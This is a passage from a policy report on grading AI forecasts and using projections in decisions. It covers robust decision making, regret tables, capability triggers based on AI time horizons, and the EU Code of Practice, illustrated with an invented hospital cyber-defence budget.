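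Grading a forecast still takes judgement even when the forecast has a deadline. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided this forecast had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose team grades its own forecasts, recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. The team never edits a prediction after publishing it and prints a reason for every grade, so readers can work out their own score.

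### What readers take in

Experiments show that readers often misread probability words even when they have the official definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports, and the volunteers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers understood "very likely" better when the sentence also gave the number. Budescu and colleagues (2014) later found the same pattern across 24 countries. Writing "unlikely (20–45%)" in the memo is therefore safer than relying on a table of definitions in an annex.

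Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials sometimes fear. In several experiments, one on the BBC News website, giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more.

Labels may work less well on stories. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) found that readers became just as absorbed in a story, and changed their beliefs about as much, whether the researchers labelled it fact or fiction. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006) warned readers that a story contained false statements, but the readers still later repeated some of them as facts. They repeated fewer when they had to mark each error as they read. A single note at the top of a scenario, like the one in *AI 2027*, may therefore do little, and a label beside each claim seems more promising.

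None of these experiments tested the four labels in the claim table. A ministry could do so cheaply by giving half of a group of officials the first version of the hospital memo and the other half the same memo with labels. A week later, it could ask all of them which claims came from a test, and whether they would still fund the defences if the memo had never mentioned the gang or the 40 hospitals.

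## Using projections in policy decisions

Even with a clearly labelled projection, the hospital officials still have to choose a policy. The usual approach is to pick the policy that does best in the most likely future. For cases where nobody can agree which future is most likely, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed robust decision making, which means choosing a policy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if some other policy would do better in any given one.

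### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

Analysts start by making four lists with the people who have a stake in the decision.

| List | What goes in it | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Factors the officials can't control | How soon criminals can use the best AI |
| Policy levers | Actions the officials could take | Installing backup systems |
| Relationships | How actions and uncertainties produce results | A hospital stays open if its backups work before the attack |
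| Measures | Standards for judging the results | Patients harmed, money spent |

A computer then runs each policy through hundreds to millions of futures. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, and they advise analysts to keep doubtful ones. A future left out at the start could be the one that happens, and analysts can remove absurd ones later.

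The next step, scenario discovery, identifies what the failures have in common. Lempert (2015) describes its tools as classification algorithms, which find the features that separate one group of cases from another.

Under the plan discussed earlier, hospital backups are installed once AI completes a month-long break-in in a test. The plan fails if criminals catch up before the backups are ready. An analyst tries four years for the test (2027 to 2030), five delays before criminals catch up (6, 12, 18, 24 or 30 months), three delays before officials act (0, 6 or 12 months) and three installation times (12, 18 or 24 months). These combine into 180 futures, and the plan fails in 108 of them.

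Criminals catch up within 18 months in 92 of the 108 cases where the plan fails, but in only 16 of the 72 where it succeeds. The year of the test doesn't affect whether the plan works, because the plan starts whenever the test happens. For this plan, an estimate of how quickly criminals catch up is therefore more useful than another forecast of when AI will reach the threshold.

The officials then revise the plan to order equipment and sign contracts in advance. If this halves the installation time, the number of futures in which the plan fails drops from 108 to 60. In 32 of those 60, officials take a year to act, so the next revision should speed up their decision. The plan now fails in a third of the futures, but this doesn't mean it has a one-in-three chance of failing, because the analyst chose the delays without judging how likely each one was.

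Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic growth and the environment, using a simple computer model called Wonderland. They rejected every fixed policy they tested and several that adjusted to meet a target. They settled on a policy that set environmental targets for ten years ahead and adjusted its measures each year to meet them, within a cost limit. Compared with the alternatives, it did well across a wide range of futures under four ways of valuing the results. RAND colleagues standing in for the parties to the debate then invented surprises to test it further. The team presented this as a demonstration of the method and made no recommendation for real environmental policy, which would have required a more detailed model and the real parties.

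### A regret table

Regret measures how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

regret = loss under this policy − smallest loss under any policy in the same future

The next table shows invented losses for the hospital budget, in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets. Each loss is spending plus damage from attacks, minus savings, such as those from ordinary attacks that the new defences stop. Preparing in stages means training staff and signing contracts now, then installing the backups when a trigger is reached.

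| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 (30) | 20 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |

Staging has the smallest maximum regret, 20. An official who cares most about avoiding a serious mistake would choose it.

Assigning probabilities to the scenarios can change which option looks best. If slow progress has an 80% chance, continued progress 15% and take-off 5%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100, or 11. That is lower than the expected loss from staging (13.5) or full preparation (28.5).

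*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents robust decision making as an alternative to analysis based on predictions, but officials still need probabilities. They can leave them until they have narrowed the choice, then ask which probabilities would change it. If continued progress stays three times as likely as take-off, waiting is cheapest only when slow progress has a chance above 73%. Staging is cheapest between 20% and 73%, and full preparation below 20%. If slow progress means no month-long projects by the end of 2028, the earlier merged forecast gives it a 61.5% chance, so staging is cheapest. Officials need to agree only on whether the probability is above 73%, not on its exact value.

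The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1950 the faults of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and it doesn't always rank policies consistently. In the hospital example, suppose someone proposes disconnecting every hospital from the internet now, with losses of 90, 90 and 10. Nobody would choose this, since its largest regret is 90, but it lowers the best possible loss in take-off from 30 to 10. That raises staging's largest regret to 40, while full preparation's stays at 30, so the choice switches from staging to full preparation. Because of such faults, Lempert and colleagues use regret to guide a discussion, and they show officials the futures in which the chosen policy does badly.

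### Steps that wait for a trigger

Preparing in stages is a simple adaptive pathway, in which officials take some steps now and plan later ones, each to begin when a set trigger is reached. The UK's Environment Agency took this approach in its 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London from tidal floods. The plan keeps several options open for the end of the century, including a new barrier, while the agency monitors sea level and the condition of the existing defences. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

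The advantage of staging depends on the trigger firing in time. If it fires too late in a take-off, the hospitals pay for the first stage and still suffer most of the damage. If this raises the loss from staging in a take-off from 50 to 90, the largest regret from staging becomes 60, and full preparation has the smallest maximum regret, 30.

Staging the spending is the better choice as long as its loss in take-off stays below 60. If the trigger fires late with probability *q*, the average loss in take-off is 50 + 40*q*, which exceeds 60 when *q* is above 25%. On these numbers, officials should stage the spending only if they expect the trigger to fire in time in at least three out of four take-offs.

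A trigger can also be too sensitive. If it fires even when progress is slow, the officials spend the full 30 in that case too, and staging has the same maximum regret as full preparation.

### What makes a good trigger

Officials must be able to observe when a trigger has been met, so it should specify the test, who runs it and the required success rate. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about ten times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds, a trigger that requires 80% success will be met 3.3 doublings after one that requires 50%. That delay is about one year at the 3.6-month doubling time used earlier, or two years at the seven-month doubling time. Access to unreleased models matters as much as the trigger's wording, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them.

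The trigger also has to leave enough lead time. Suppose installation takes 18 months, officials need three months to decide, and criminals catch up six months after AI first completes month-long break-ins. The trigger must then fire 18 + 3 − 6, or 15, months before AI reaches that level. For a working month of 160 hours and a doubling time of *D* months, the trigger should be set at

160 × 2^(−15/*D*) hours

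The trigger is a task of about 36 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, and nine hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. By Faisal's account, the best models have already reached about 40 hours on METR's software tests. If AI is similarly skilled at break-ins, the officials should already have started the installation, whichever doubling rate is right. They could still gain time by shortening the installation, which would let them set the trigger at a longer task.

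Companies may also try to influence the result. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, substantially different from the model it released, in a public ranking of chatbots. Meta had a reason to score high, but a company that expects a high score to bring new regulation has a reason to score low or delay the test. A secret test run by an outside body is harder to manipulate in either direction.

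Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one. Suppose each of three indicators detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a trigger that needs any two of them detects the danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm only 3% of the time. Three indicators that all use METR's time horizons would give much less protection, because they would tend to be wrong at the same time.

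Finally, someone must be obliged to act when the trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single result changed policy dramatically. In their view, the right response depends too much on circumstances to be fixed in advance. But the same history also supports a firmer commitment, because in most of those cases nobody had promised to act.

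Officials could commit to making a decision without committing in advance to what it will be. For example, the finance ministry could release the installation money 30 days after the trigger fires unless a minister publishes a reason to withhold it. The minister could still respond to a false alarm but couldn't ignore the result. Such a commitment can also win support for the plan at the start. Lempert and colleagues suggest, for example, that an environmental study before a construction project may attract the most support if everyone believes its findings will decide whether the project goes ahead.

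### The two triggers RAND suggests

Sarma and colleagues suggest that either of two developments should lead officials to revise plans that assume slow AI progress. The first is AI being able to complete several-week software projects on its own, and the second is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research.

On METR's tests, AI could meet the first trigger between about March and June 2027, because two weeks of work is 80 hours, one doubling above the level Faisal reports. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the 50% horizon was about three hours in October 2026, the same two rates give dates from early 2028 to mid-2029. The trigger's wording doesn't specify which kind of task counts.

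In either case, the trigger would fire too late for the 18-month installation to be finished in time. One more doubling would take AI from two-week to month-long tasks in 3.6 to seven months, and criminals would catch up six months later. The ministry would have 10 to 13 months, but it needs 21 to decide and build. The trigger is more useful for reopening plans that assume slow progress, which is how RAND intends it to be used.

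The second trigger may already have fired, depending on how officials measure it. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Under the bottleneck formula used earlier, AI would produce that speed-up by doing 43% of the research at 20 times human speed, or 62% at three times human speed, so its share could be below or above one half. This calculation is rough because it assumes that faster research produces equally faster progress.

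Nobody outside the companies can currently resolve this. Sarma and colleagues note that the best evidence, such as records of code changes and internal productivity measures, belongs to the companies, and that most public evidence comes from researchers with reasons to stress AI's contribution. They add that if research is getting harder, AI might do a rising share of it without progress speeding up. A better trigger would combine AI's share of research with a measure of how fast the resulting models improve.

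Sarma and colleagues also set out what each kind of policy needs before its evidence arrives.

| Policy | What should set its timing | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities | Access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them |
| Research and competitiveness | Steady support at all times | Long-term funding |
| Help for displaced workers | Job losses, wages and productivity | Unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that move with the worker |

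The last row shows the limits of waiting for a trigger, because Sarma and colleagues expect systems for helping workers to take years of legislative and administrative work. They therefore distinguish these systems, along with technical staff and testing centres, from policies that make sense only if AI arrives early or late. These preparations are useful on almost any timeline, so officials can fund them without waiting.

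### How UK departments use scenarios

The Government Office for Science says departments have used its AI scenarios to stress-test policies. It recommends asking, for each scenario, how a policy would perform and what would have to change for the policy to meet its aims. The office wrote the scenarios for the whole government, so policy teams are also meant to add details from their own field.

For the hospital plan, such a test might start with a trigger that fires when AI completes a month-long project.

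| Scenario | What happens to the staged plan |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The trigger never fires, and the officials lose only the cost of the first stage |
| Open Frontier | The trigger never fires, but attacks disrupt hospitals anyway |
| Augmented Growth | The trigger fires, and good security gives the officials time to install the backups |
| Transformation Economy | The trigger fires, but the backups depend on AI from two US companies |
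| Take-Off | The trigger fires, probably too late |

The regret table does not show a problem that arises in the Open Frontier scenario, where criminals with open models overwhelm the defenders even though AI handles only tasks that take people days. The officials therefore need a second trigger, such as a rise in successful attacks on hospitals or a narrowing gap between open and closed models.

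The office wants its scenarios to become a shared baseline for planning across government. This would stop departments from making plans that assume incompatible futures, but any future missing from the scenarios would be missing from every department's baseline. For example, none of the scenarios combines month-long AI projects with weak defences. Each department should add at least one scenario of its own in which its plan might fail.

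### What the EU asks of developers

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can use their own projections to help comply with the law. Those who sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to define tiers for the systemic risks their models pose. They also agree to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

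These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", so the code permits a range but doesn't clearly require one. It does require justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Developers may also draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers. Shared estimates could save effort, but regulators shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent evidence.

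The code links the estimates to action much as an adaptive pathway does. Developers describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, and they choose points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which to run lighter tests. They review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Early reviews matter because time horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months.

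The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, gets an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its confirmation. Comparing the estimates is harder because each developer defines its own tiers. A company with five narrow tiers might expect to reach the next one in six months, while one with two broad tiers might expect to take three years, even if both foresee the same progress. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out more generally that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that regulators can compare them without dictating them.

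The code also covers who must act. The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The health ministry could copy this arrangement. For example, the head of hospital networks could own the risk, a technical unit could watch the trigger, an auditor could check both and a minister could oversee them.

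The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers quickly, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

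The AI Office also discussed with the code's signatories in July how data on real-world use could complement tests made before a model's release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such data could supply the second trigger that the Open Frontier test requires.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can change the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues use Moore's law as an example. Chip companies built their plans around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company expected to fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can likewise attract the money and staff that make it happen.

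Suppose AI has a 20% chance of reaching some level by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability *p* raises that chance to 0.2 + 0.5*p*. An analyst who publishes 20% raises the true chance to 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Warnings can have the opposite effect, making the predicted event less likely. Suppose the chance of a major hospital attack is 60% without a warning and 0.6 − 0.5*p* after a published forecast of probability *p*. A published forecast of 60% then cuts the chance to 30%. The forecast will probably look like a false alarm, even though it helped prevent the attack. A forecast of 40% would again stay correct after publication, but analysts can't simply calculate such a number because nobody knows how strong these effects really are.

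Forecasters can publish a separate forecast for each policy, such as the chance of an attack with and without new defences. If the government builds the defences, officials can later check only the forecast that assumed them. Separate forecasts also give officials what they need for the regret table, which requires a loss for each policy in each future.

### Interested forecasters and convenient scenarios

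People who produce projections often gain from particular results. AI companies can use forecasts of fast progress to attract investors, and researchers who warn of danger can use them to raise funds. Sarma and colleagues report that outside evaluations often give substantially lower scores than developers publish.

A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a financial interest in it, and sometimes only the interested party has the data. Governments can depend less on such forecasters by paying for tests of their own and placing people inside the companies. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams in the leading AI companies, and Uuk reports that the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Official bodies have interests too, since an agency that monitors a danger may want a larger budget. They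 should publish their methods and let others repeat their tests where security allows.

Officials can also get the answer they want by choosing which futures to consider. In the regret table, full preparation has no regret if they remove slow progress, and waiting has none if they keep only slow progress. The health department kept three UK scenarios, none of which includes slow progress, so a decision about hospital defences based on them would favour heavy spending from the start.

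Robust decision making can be abused in the same way, because someone has to choose which uncertainties to include and what ranges to give them. Lempert and colleagues try to limit this by involving people with different values and expectations. A ministry could go further by asking a critic of its plan to choose one of the futures, and by publishing the conditions in which the plan fails.

### Delay and overspending

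Staging makes it easy for officials to avoid a hard decision. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can "feign adaptivity" in the hope that time will solve the problem or someone else will have to deal with it. A minister who promises to act "when the evidence is clear" has made no commitment, because the minister decides what counts as clear. A real staged plan specifies the trigger, funds the first stage now and sets a date for a new decision even if the trigger is never met.

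The opposite danger is spending without limit. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. They reply that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify almost any precaution, since a supporter can always point to a possible catastrophe. The harms of too much caution, such as research that never happens or rules that only large companies can afford to follow, are also harder to see.

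In the hospital example, an advocate of full preparation might claim that staging would lose 500 in a take-off, rather than 50. The largest regret of staging would then be 470, so the smallest-regret rule would favour full preparation however unlikely take-off was. Officials can respond by calculating how likely take-off would have to be for full preparation to have a lower expected loss than staging. If continued progress keeps its 15% chance, the probability of take-off would have to be above about 3.5%. The advocate should have to defend both a probability that high and the loss of 500.

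A spending limit also helps. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends a "safety valve" for climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive. The hospital plan could cap the first stage at £10 million and require a new decision before anyone exceeds it. The cap should apply only until the trigger fires, or it would block the installation when hospitals need it most.
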